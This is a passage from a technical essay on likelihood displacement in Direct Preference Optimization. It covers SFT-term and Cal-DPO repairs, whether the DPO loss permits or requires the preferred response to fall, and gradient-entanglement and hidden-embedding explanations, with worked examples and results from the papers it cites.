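Under plain DPO the two weights are always equal, so the preferred response loses probability whenever the downward push affects it more than its own upward push does. With the SFT term, the preferred response loses probability only if the downward push has more than about 3.3 times the effect per unit of weight. Yuan and colleagues derive the general condition, which shows that a higher ratio of upward to downward weight makes it easier for the preferred response to rise. The SFT term also gives different losses to the two outcomes in the example, which plain DPO scored equally. From 1.693 at the start, the loss now increases to 1.754 if the preferred response's log-probability falls to −12 and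 decreases to 1.454 if it rises to −9.

As training widens the margin, both of DPO's weights shrink towards zero, but the SFT term's weight stays constant. *3D-Properties* (2024) presents this as an advantage because the preferred response can keep improving after the dispreferred one's probability has fallen close to zero. But Cho and colleagues warn that the SFT term increasingly dominates and can pull the model far from its reference. They calculate that with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's upward push.

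That tenfold figure assumes an SFT loss that is not divided by length. Pang's version does divide it, so a 100-token response gets an SFT weight of 0.01, compared with an initial DPO weight of 0.05. The SFT term outweighs the DPO term only after the margin has grown by about 22. Cho and colleagues are still right that the weight must be chosen carefully. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tuned it for AlpacaEval 2 and found that the best value was only 0.03.

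Several large developers added an SFT loss to DPO in 2024. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses dropping consistently during DPO, "even if chosen responses are high-quality". Long training also tended to overfit, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on others. Nvidia added a weighted SFT loss to mitigate these problems, and used a reward model to select good chosen responses so that the model wouldn't learn from poor ones. The preference data did not come from the reference model, so the KL argument gives less reason to expect a fall in likelihood than it would with on-policy data.

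Meta trained Llama 3 with an SFT loss term with a weight of 0.2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives two reasons for this: to keep the desired formatting and to stop the log probability of preferred responses from falling. Tencent's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) also gives the second reason. Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4, two of the best-known models that Lambert lists as trained with DPO, therefore used a modified loss. Their developers evidently regarded the fall as unwelcome, though their use of a fix doesn't show how much it helped.

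### Cal-DPO and an absolute scale

In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) blame the fall on the fact that DPO fixes only the difference between two implicit rewards. Their remedy gives each response a target of its own. Writing *u* for the implicit reward divided by β, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(u^+-u^-)+\left(u^+-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\left(u^-+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

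With β = 0.1, the targets are +5 for the preferred response and −5 for the dispreferred one. In the worked example, the squared terms sum to 49 when the preferred response falls to −12 and the dispreferred one to −16, but only 25 when they end at −9 and −13.

Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7b-sft on UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses fell below zero, while under Cal-DPO it kept rising. Accuracy on GSM8K was 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. The drop under DPO is consistent with the idea that a model becomes less capable when preferred responses become less likely. However, SLiC, an older method whose loss they describe as depending only on the margin, reached 33.7%. Giving rewards an absolute scale, as Cal-DPO does, therefore can't be the only way to avoid the loss of accuracy.

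The Cal-DPO paper also argues that with enough data and a flexible enough model, Cal-DPO reaches the same optimal policy as RLHF. The theorem applies to a loss that contains the true rewards, but the practical version replaces these with +½ and −½ and leaves out log *Z*(*x*), the normalizing term that cancelled when Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have reward +½ and the other half −½. With β = 0.1, the log ratios at the RLHF optimum are then about +0.7 and −9.3. Cal-DPO's targets are +5 and −5, which have the same difference but are both too high. The model can't reach +5, because the preferred responses already hold half of the probability and can at most double it. In such a case, Cal-DPO keeps pushing the preferred responses above their probability at the RLHF optimum.

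### Whether a repaired loss is still DPO

All three repairs face the same objection. The claim that the fall is inherent is about models that minimise the DPO loss, and each repair changes that loss by adding a term. A repair that works shows that a modified DPO avoids the fall, but it doesn't refute the claim about DPO itself.

Changing the objective can move the model away from the RLHF optimum. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C and β = 1, that optimum gives A a probability of 0.7, but A makes up only about 60% of the preferred responses. An SFT term pulls A's probability towards 60%, which takes probability away from the best response. DPO-Positive's penalty also works against the optimum, because B and C lose probability there and the penalty applies to the pairs in which raters prefer them.

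Two papers try to justify including the SFT term in the objective. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) derives it by minimising the DPO loss while keeping the average log probability of preferred responses above a chosen floor. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) addresses the risk that a reward learned from limited data may be too high for some responses. It seeks the policy that does best under a deliberately pessimistic reward model, and finds that an SFT loss supplies this pessimism. Both derivations give a reason for the term, but in both it is an addition to the original DPO loss.

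Preference training aims to produce good responses, so there is no reason to keep a particular loss if another works better. DPO may also fall short of its own aim, which is to reach the RLHF optimum. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that when a model is too constrained to represent the true rewards, DPO can miss that optimum and even lower the average reward, however much clean data it has. They modify the loss to get closer to the optimum.

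If good responses are the standard, a repair has to improve the model's output, and raising the preferred log probability is not enough. The SFT term did less well in Xiao and colleagues' comparison on summaries and dialogue than in Pang's on mathematics. Xiao and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B and had GPT-4 judge its output against both the SFT model's text and the preferred responses. The table gives the average of the two win rates, in percent.

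| Method | TL;DR summaries | HH dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| DPO-Positive | 65.9 | 63.3 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 62.3 | 60.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5 | 69.1 |

Adding the SFT term gave worse results than plain DPO on both tasks, and DPO-Positive did better than plain DPO on one and worse on the other. Only Cal-DPO, Xiao and colleagues' own method, improved on plain DPO in both. This fits a narrower version of the repair view, in which stopping the fall helps most when the preferred response is correct and most alternatives are wrong. Safety training may be another such case, since Razin and colleagues found that displacement could turn refusals into harmful answers.

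Researchers are still proposing repairs, such as the one in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), but their practical benefit remains disputed. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none significantly outperformed the original. Yuan's own model, trained with an SFT term, kept the implicit reward of preferred responses almost flat but still lost 30 points on one task.

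## Whether the DPO loss permits or requires the fall

The repairs of 2024 add a term that depends on the preferred response's own probability, because the original loss has none. Whether the original loss permits or requires that probability to fall is a separate question from how training proceeds. It depends on the loss's minimisers, the policies that bring it as low as it can go. The loss permits the fall if some minimisers make the preferred response less likely than it was under the reference model. If all of them do, the loss requires the fall, which would then be inherent in DPO in the strictest sense.

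### Minimisers that almost never give the preferred response

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that DPO permits an extreme fall. They assume that no response appears in more than one preference pair and that the model has a separate parameter for every response. The loss on each pair keeps decreasing towards zero as its margin grows, and under these assumptions every margin can grow at once. All the margins are therefore infinite at every global minimiser, whatever the value of β (Proposition 1).

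No log probability can exceed zero, so an infinite margin means that the dispreferred response has probability zero. By Corollary 1, a policy is a global minimiser exactly when it gives no probability to any dispreferred response and some probability, however small, to every preferred one. The loss is therefore underspecified, because its minimisers include both a policy that always gives preferred responses and one that puts nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

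Real language models give every response a nonzero probability, so they can approach this minimum but never reach it. They can still reach any low loss above it while giving the preferred response a very low probability. Suppose the reference model makes the preferred response twice as probable as the dispreferred one, and the trained model gives the preferred response a probability of one in a billion. With β = 1, the loss is 0.01 if the dispreferred response has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². With β = 0.1, the same loss requires a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. A smaller β therefore requires a less probable dispreferred response, but no value of β prevents the preferred response from becoming this improbable.

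Fisch and colleagues accept that β can slow the approach to such a policy, but write that it "cannot alter the final destination". The speed matters in practice because developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback with several values of β and found that larger values kept the model closer to its reference.

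Fisch and colleagues point out that most datasets contain one or a few judgements per pair, while models have billions of parameters. Disjoint pairs are therefore common, but the assumption that each response has separate parameters is unrealistic, because a language model uses the same parameters for all responses. This sharing affects whether the DPO loss can require a fall.

### One equation for two probabilities

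Infinite margins come from data in which the same response always wins. If raters disagree, the best margin is finite, but the loss is still underspecified. Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. The loss is lowest when the preferred response is 20 times as probable as the dispreferred one. This ratio is best, for example, when β = 1 and raters choose the preferred response in ten out of eleven comparisons.

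This gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. Asadi and colleagues offer 0.4 and 0.02 as one solution and 0.004 and 0.0002 as another. (The paper prints 0.001 in the second solution, which does not give a ratio of 20.) The table adds a third solution, in which the pair keeps its combined probability of 0.03. The last column gives the average log ratio over the reference model's responses, assuming that all responses outside the pair change by the same factor.

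| Policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | All others | Average log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Preferred response rises steeply | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.58 | −0.432 |
| Pair keeps its total | 0.0286 | 0.00143 | 0.97 | −0.012 |
| Preferred response falls | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.9958 | −0.046 |

The three trained policies have exactly the same DPO loss, although one multiplies the preferred response's probability by 20 and another divides it by five. The KL identity holds for all three, since every average in the last column is negative, so we can't use it to predict which policy to expect. The average falls most for the policy that most increases the preferred response's probability.

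Of all the policies with a ratio of 20, the one that keeps the pair's total probability unchanged has the smallest KL(π_ref‖π). That policy raises the preferred response's probability, because the preferred response now has a larger share of the same total. A model that lowers it has therefore moved further from its reference, by this measure, than the wider margin required.

Fisch and colleagues propose adding this KL divergence to the DPO loss as a penalty. Of the three policies, the penalty would favour the one that keeps the pair's total probability. In their experiments, a penalty of this kind reduced the fall in the probabilities of both responses.

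Stopping training early also leaves the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses undetermined. When each preference pair has a single fixed winner, training ends at some finite margin, and many combinations of the two probabilities give that margin.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem "likelihood underdetermination" and trace it to a part of the loss that standard DPO computes on too few responses. Let *d* be the preferred response's implicit reward minus that of the dispreferred one. Then the loss for a pair splits into two terms:

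$$-\log\sigma(d) \;=\; -\frac{d}{2} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\Big[-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)\Big]$$

The first term favours a larger difference. The second is smallest when *d* is zero, so it pulls the two implicit rewards together. If DPO computed the second term over pairs drawn from all possible responses, it would pull the whole model back towards the reference, because all the implicit rewards are equal only when the model matches the reference. Standard DPO computes it only for the pairs in the dataset, where it restrains the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards but not a rise or fall that they share.

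The second term is the same whichever response won, so it needs no preference labels, and in principle one can compute it for every response. Guo and colleagues prove that if one does so and an optimum exists, the ratio of a response's final probability to its reference probability is the same value, *C*, for all responses without labels. The ratio is above *C* for responses that did better than average in the comparisons and below *C* for those that did worse.

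With its regulariser fully restored, the loss therefore requires the preferred response to gain probability when a prompt has only one pair, which is the usual case. The preferred response has the highest ratio, and if even that ratio were below one, the probabilities would add up to less than one. However, an optimum does not always exist, and summing over every possible response is impractical, so the method Guo and colleagues use treats all unlabelled responses as a single response.

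### A different problem with the same loss

Asadi and colleagues also present an argument that comes closer to "requires". They change the RLHF objective so that it penalizes departures from the reference model only for responses in the dataset. With *S* for the set of responses to a prompt that appear in the data, the new objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\sum_{y\in S}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

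Putting the best policy for this objective into the Bradley-Terry model gives the ordinary DPO loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proves a general version of this result (Lemma 1) for a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence.

Each term of the restricted penalty is negative when a response is less probable than under the reference model, and it is lowest when the response has 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its reference probability. In the full KL divergence, other responses must then become more probable, and their positive terms at least make up for the negative ones. The restricted penalty leaves out those other responses, so the objective rewards a policy for making the responses in the dataset less likely.

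For a response in the dataset, the solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\hat r}{\beta}-1\right)$$

where *r̂* is the highest reward of any response outside the dataset. (The formula applies as long as these probabilities add up to less than one.) Taking the log ratio for two responses and subtracting cancels both *r̂* and the −1, which is why the restricted problem leads to the same loss as RLHF. Lemma 2 follows directly. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as that of *y*, the exponent is −1 or less, and *y* ends with at most 1/*e* of its reference probability. This applies to preferred and dispreferred responses alike. Everything they lose goes to the unseen responses with the highest reward.

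*Displacement-Resistant Extensions* calls the assumption about unseen responses mild, since a prompt typically has two responses in the dataset and a vast number outside it. The assumption holds if an unseen response is as good as the preferred one, so the lemma applies even when the preferred response is a perfect solution to a mathematics problem, as long as there is another perfect solution outside the dataset. The assumption is less likely to hold for one-word answers, where the preferred response may be the only good one.

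The restricted problem and RLHF can have very different optima. In the earlier example of a model that solves a problem one time in eight, the RLHF optimum makes every correct solution almost eight times as probable. The restricted problem's optimum would reduce the probability of a correct solution in the dataset to 37% of its reference value, assuming another correct solution is not in the dataset.

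The lemmas show that the same loss has two derivations, one of which leads to a policy with this property, but they do not show that DPO requires a fall. Training on the loss is the same whichever derivation the developers had in mind. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* describes the restricted problem as "conceptually problematic" and says that its results concern optimal solutions, not training dynamics. The paper uses Lemma 2 mainly to choose a different penalty, on which it bases its SquaredPO loss. It proves only that its condition on the penalty is necessary for preventing displacement.

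The restricted problem doesn't always lower the preferred response's probability, either. With β = 1, the solution 0.4 and 0.02 is optimal if the preferred response's reward is 4.0 higher than that of the best unseen response, and the solution 0.004 and 0.0002 is optimal if it is 0.6 lower. Comparing two responses in the dataset gives no information about that difference.

The optimal policy in ordinary RLHF also depends on the rewards of unseen responses. Again with β = 1, the policy that gives the preferred response probability 0.4 and the dispreferred response 0.02 is the RLHF optimum if all unseen responses have a reward 3.5 below that of the preferred response. If their reward is 1.6 above it, the optimal probabilities are 0.004 and 0.0002. So RLHF itself can produce a large fall if the unseen responses really are better. The comparisons in the dataset are equally consistent with both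 cases.

### What full coverage would settle

Comparisons that reach every response would remove this freedom, provided that the model could represent any probability distribution. Suppose that rewards are finite, that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the data contain unlimited comparisons. The average loss for a pair is then lowest when the model predicts the raters' choices exactly, which means that the difference in implicit reward equals the true difference:

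$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)} = r(x,y)-r(x,y')$$

If this holds for all pairs, each response's implicit reward differs from its true reward by the same constant. The probabilities must sum to one, so the constant must be −β log *Z*(*x*), and the policy is π\*, the RLHF optimum. Fisch and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for a related loss, which fits the differences between known rewards by least squares. Their proof also relies on the fact that, with full coverage, probabilities that sum to one cannot all rise or all fall together.

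In the earlier example, the RLHF optimum gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If raters compare only A with B, the loss fixes the ratio of those two probabilities at 3.5, so probabilities of 0.07, 0.02 and 0.91 give the same loss as the optimum. If raters also compare B with C, the loss fixes a second ratio, and only the optimum minimizes it. Raters needn't compare A with C, because coverage is sufficient when a chain of comparisons links all the responses.

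No language dataset comes close to this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Theoretical work therefore has to assume that the data are informative enough. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that the gap between DPO and the RLHF optimum vanishes as comparisons accumulate, assuming that the set of candidate responses is informative, that the model can represent the right answer, and that the DPO loss has a unique minimiser. The last assumption fails in the examples above.

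Even with full coverage, a preferred response can become less likely. In the same example, B falls from 0.3 to 0.2 at the optimum, although raters usually prefer it to C. Under these ideal conditions the loss has only one minimiser, so it requires B to fall, which is the right result because A is better. This is the strongest case for the view that a fall can be part of DPO working as intended. The loss also requires the best response to become more likely, unless all responses are equally good.

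Knowing that the minimum is right in theory also tells us little about a model that stops short of it. *Preference learning made easy* compares two policies over three responses. The first has a DPO loss of about 0.59 and the second about 0.64, yet the first is further from the starting model and wins slightly less often against it (0.69 versus 0.70). So a policy can have a lower DPO loss and still be worse on both measures, even though DPO has the same target as an objective that balances win rate against distance from the starting model.

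### When DPO and RLHF part ways

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee drop the assumption that the model is unrestricted. In a talk on the work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) describes the ideal as a model in which you can "wiggle each output probability independently" of the others. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one probability changes many others.

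DPO estimates a reward function, but it can express only the implicit rewards of policies that the model can represent. If the true rewards are not among them, the estimator is misspecified. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then chooses the expressible rewards that best match the raters' choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The same procedure gives the RLHF optimum when the true rewards are expressible, but otherwise the result depends on which pairs the developers collected.

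One example has a single prompt, three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one adjustable number, θ. The responses' probabilities are proportional to *e*^θ, *e*^−θ and 1, and θ starts at zero, so each response starts with a probability of one third. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ. But raising θ lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest reward.

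With β = 10, θ rises to about 0.1. The probability of the best response drops from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. RLHF in the same model would instead lower θ and raise the probability of the best response to about 35%. DPO would do the same if nearly all the comparisons were between the first two responses. The data are clean and unlimited in both cases.

The example shows that a loss and a restricted model can together require the probability of the best response to fall. Gopalan and colleagues count likelihood displacement among the failures that their approach can explain. By Razin and colleagues' definition, however, this dataset shows no displacement on average, because the first response is preferred in most pairs and the average log probability of preferred responses rises by about 0.07. Displacement does occur in the few pairs where the best response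 is preferred. It also occurs very slightly where the third response is preferred, since that response's probability falls from 33.3% to 33.2%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, attribute the problem to the reference model. At the RLHF optimum, the margin equals the reference model's margin plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference margin is −5, the reward difference is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the optimal margin is −5 + 3 = −2, so the RLHF optimum still gives the dispreferred response more probability. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO implicitly assumes this never happens, and they state in Theorem 3.5 that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the optimal margin is positive for every pair.

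That claim seems too strong. The substitution that turns the RLHF optimum into the DPO loss works whatever the sign of the margin. With enough comparisons from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's best margin in this example is also −2. With only one label per pair, DPO keeps pushing the margin upwards and overshoots the optimum, but this also happens when the reference margin is positive. Yang and colleagues do establish that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee that the model ranks the pair correctly. But ranking is separate from displacement, since a preferred response can gain probability and still be less likely than the dispreferred one.

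*Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that practical training constraints can obscure the link between DPO and RLHF. It instead derives DPO from a statistical estimation problem that remains valid under those constraints. If this is right, the RLHF optimum may be the wrong standard for judging a constrained model's behavior.

### What a proof of "requires" would need

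Corollary 1 proves that the DPO loss can be minimised while the probability of preferred responses falls, and it covers a whole class of policies rather than a single example. But the same class includes policies that give preferred responses nearly all the probability, so the corollary does not show how often models end up with policies that lower it.

The DPO loss requires a fall only if every available policy that reduces the loss also makes preferred responses less likely on average. This is false for an unrestricted model with one pair per prompt. The policy with probabilities 0.4 and 0.02 is a counterexample, and so is the one that keeps the pair's total probability unchanged. If a fall is required, the cause must therefore be something besides the loss, such as a limit on what the model can represent.

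Such limits can be enough to force the fall in a bag-of-words model, which Fisch and colleagues analyse. In this model, each word has the same probability at every position, regardless of the preceding words. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, *a* and *b*, and "a b" is preferred to "b b". If *a* has probability *p*, the preferred response has probability *p*(1 − *p*) and the dispreferred one (1 − *p*)². The loss falls only when the margin between them widens, which requires raising *p*. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is highest at *p* = 0.5, every reduction in the loss from that point lowers the preferred response's probability. At *p* = 0.8, it has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16, while the probability of "a a", which no rater has seen, has risen from 0.25 to 0.64.

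The fall is unavoidable here, but only because the model, unlike a modern language model, can't learn to write *a* first and *b* second. Even in the bag-of-words model, the fall depends on the starting point. From *p* = 0.2, the preferred response would gain probability until *p* reached 0.5.

Experiments also count against the claim that the DPO loss always requires displacement. When Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO on Reddit summaries without SFT, the implicit rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero, so an ordinary language model can learn from the unmodified loss without displacement. A narrower claim could still be true, for example that displacement always follows when a model starts from SFT on the preferred responses. Proving it would require explaining how the model's shared parameters, its starting point and gradient descent together determine which of the many policies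 allowed by the loss the model learns.

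## What drives the fall during training

Many policies have the same DPO loss, so the policy a model learns depends on the path training takes. Each step changes parameters that affect both responses in a pair. The margin between them grows, but the preferred response can gain or lose probability, depending on how similarly the model represents the two responses.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues derive a condition for the fall from a single training step. Let *a* be the gradient of the preferred response's log probability and *b* that of the dispreferred response's. Each has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that raises its response's log probability fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters by *C*(*a* − *b*), where the positive number *C* combines the learning rate, β and the weight that the loss puts on the pair. For a small step, a response's log probability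 changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that move:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\approx C\big(\|a\|^2-\langle a,b\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle a,b\rangle-\|b\|^2\big)$$

The inner product ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ appears in both expressions, so the change in each response's log probability depends on the other's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The inner product is large when a parameter change that raises one response's log probability also raises the other's. The preferred response loses probability when ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ exceeds ‖*a*‖². The table gives three examples, with changes in units of *C*.

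| ‖*a*‖² (preferred) | ‖*b*‖² (dispreferred) | ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The margin changes by *C*‖*a* − *b*‖², which is never negative. A small step therefore can't lower the log probability of the preferred response while raising that of the dispreferred one, but every other combination is possible. On the TL;DR summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that both log probabilities tended to rise in one run and fall in another.

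Equivalently, the preferred response falls when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds ‖*a*‖/‖*b*‖. That ratio is 2/3 in the first two rows, and the cosine is 0.83 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so the preferred response falls only in the first. Since a cosine is never above one, the preferred response can fall only if the dispreferred response has the longer gradient, and Yuan and colleagues report that it often does. One reason is that unlikely tokens tend to have longer gradients than likely ones, so the imbalance can grow as training makes the dispreferred response less likely.

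In an experiment on labelling tweets, Yuan and colleagues compared the gradients of individual tokens in two responses that differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The gradients of those two words had a negative cosine, so training could easily move them apart. The shared words around them had much higher cosines, some close to 1. Most of the entanglement therefore comes from the shared words rather than the words that carry the preference.

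However, the condition is less reliable for predicting when a fall will happen, though it explains well how one can. In that experiment, the preferred response lost probability when both responses ended in the same extra words, even though its measured gradients satisfied the condition for a rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The condition also considers one pair at a time and assumes plain gradient descent, while practical training mixes many pairs and usually rescales the gradient.

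### Token unembeddings and hidden embeddings

Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to the last stage of the model. The network converts the text so far into a vector *h*, the hidden embedding. Each token *z* in the vocabulary has its own vector *W*_z, the token unembedding. The token's score is the inner product ⟨*W*_z, *h*⟩, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities.

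When both responses are one token long and training can change the unembeddings but not *h*, a DPO step raises the preferred token's score, lowers the dispreferred token's score by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. The preferred token's probability must therefore rise. Razin and colleagues prove this for any starting probabilities (Proposition 3), and Yuan and colleagues prove it for a model that starts with equal probabilities on a set of tokens (Theorem 1).

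In a real model *h* changes too, and this makes a fall possible. Razin and colleagues treat *h* as a parameter that training can adjust directly, a simplification called the unconstrained features model. DPO moves *h* in the direction *W*_y⁺ − *W*_y⁻, which changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. With *p*⁺, *p*⁻ and *p*_z for the tokens' current probabilities, their Theorem 4 gives the rate of change of the preferred token's log probability as a positive constant times

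$$m-(1-p^++p^-)\,\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle-\sum_{z\ne y^+,\,y^-}p_z\,\langle W_z,\,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

where

$$m=(1-p^+)\|W_{y^+}\|^2+p^-\|W_{y^-}\|^2+(1-p^++p^-)\|h\|^2$$

The term *m* is never negative, so it pushes the preferred token's probability up. The next term pushes that probability down when the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens point in similar directions. The sum pushes it down when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two, because those other tokens then take probability from the preferred token.

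A model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how training to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. In the table, the first coordinate is negative for "No" and more negative for "Never", and ‖*h*‖² is 1. The table lists changes per unit of step size.

| Token | Probability | Unembedding | Score change from moving *h* | Score change from moving unembeddings | Change in log probability |
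|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.6 | (−2, 1) | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Never (dispreferred) | 0.1 | (−3, 0) | −3 | −1 | −4.5 |
| Yes | 0.3 | (2, 1) | +3 | 0 | +2.5 |

The difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Moving *h* in that direction takes it away from negative words in general, which helps "Yes" most. In the theorem's terms, *m* is 3.4, the similarity of the two unembeddings subtracts 3.0, and "Yes" subtracts 0.9, leaving −0.5, so "No" falls. If ‖*h*‖² were 4 instead of 1, *m* would be 4.9 and "No" would rise. The same pair and loss can therefore produce a rise or a fall, depending on the model's internal geometry.

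By Theorem 5, the tokens outside the pair that gain most are those whose unembeddings align best with *W*_y⁺ − *W*_y⁻. Razin and colleagues split this difference into a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was longer for all six combinations of model and token pair they tested. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part along the unembedding of "No" had length 0.16 and the part at right angles had length 3.14, so moving *h* along the difference barely changed the logit of "No" directly. Yet this combination had the smallest fall of the six in their main experiment, so these lengths alone don't predict the size of the fall.

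### Longer responses and the CHES score

A response with many tokens has a hidden embedding at every position. All positions share the same unembeddings, so an update that raises or lowers a token's probability at one position also changes the model's predictions at positions with similar hidden embeddings. Theorem 6 adds these effects to the ones above. Each pair of positions contributes the inner product of its two hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's prediction errors at those positions. Usually, similarity between the hidden embeddings of the preferred and dispreferred responses lowers the preferred response's probability, while similarity among the preferred response's own hidden embeddings raises it.

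The coefficients can have either sign. Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69% were positive across three models and two datasets. They set all of them to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

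- *h* with the subscript *x*, *y*⁺_<k is the hidden embedding that the model computes from the prompt and the preferred response's tokens before position *k*. The first sum adds these vectors over the whole response.
- The sum over *k*′ does the same for the dispreferred response.
- The inner product of the two sums measures how much the responses overlap inside the model.
- The last term subtracts the preferred response's overlap with itself.

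If the preferred response's sum is (3, 1), a dispreferred sum of (5, 2) gives a score of 17 − 10 = 7, while a dispreferred sum of (1, 2) gives 5 − 10 = −5. A higher score predicts a larger fall, and Razin and colleagues later confirmed this ranking by training on subsets of real preference data.

The score has the same form as Yuan's condition but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It is positive when ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ > ‖*a*‖², where *a* and *b* are now those sums. But it leaves out *m* and the unembedding terms, so zero is not an exact boundary between rising and falling likelihood.

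The score also depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B and the UltraFeedback dataset, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer dispreferred response usually adds to the overlap. Razin and colleagues therefore also define a length-normalized version, which divides the inner product by the product of the two responses' lengths, and the subtracted term by the square of the preferred response's length.

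### One prompt and one token

In the simplest test of this theory, Razin and colleagues applied DPO to one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The prompts came from the Persona dataset and contained statements about whether the ends justify the means. Each run took 100 steps with β = 0.1, either after SFT or without it. They discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step, leaving five to ten runs for each combination of model and token pair.

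The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | With SFT first | Without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
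| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

The falls ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 with SFT and from 0.10 to 0.99 without it. They were smaller without SFT in four of the six combinations. IPO, another loss that depends only on the margin, produced falls of 0.01 to 0.87, so the effect is not unique to DPO.

However, many of these falls were temporary. With SFT, the preferred token ended the 100 steps well above its starting probability in four of the six combinations. For "Sure" in Llama-3-8B, the average gain was 0.86. The exceptions were "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B and "Yes" over "No" in Llama-3-8B, where lower-case or spaced forms of the preferred word had largely replaced it by the end. Razin's definition of displacement compares the start of training with the end, so most of these experiments meet it only if the comparison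 begins partway through training.

In the best-known result, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" makes it answer "Yes". This effect was also brief. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three tokens that gained the most in all eight runs. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. The increase lasted longer with IPO, where "Yes" was still up by 0.50 at step 25. In Llama-3-8B, "No" and "Never" each reached the top three in only one of five runs, again at step 5.

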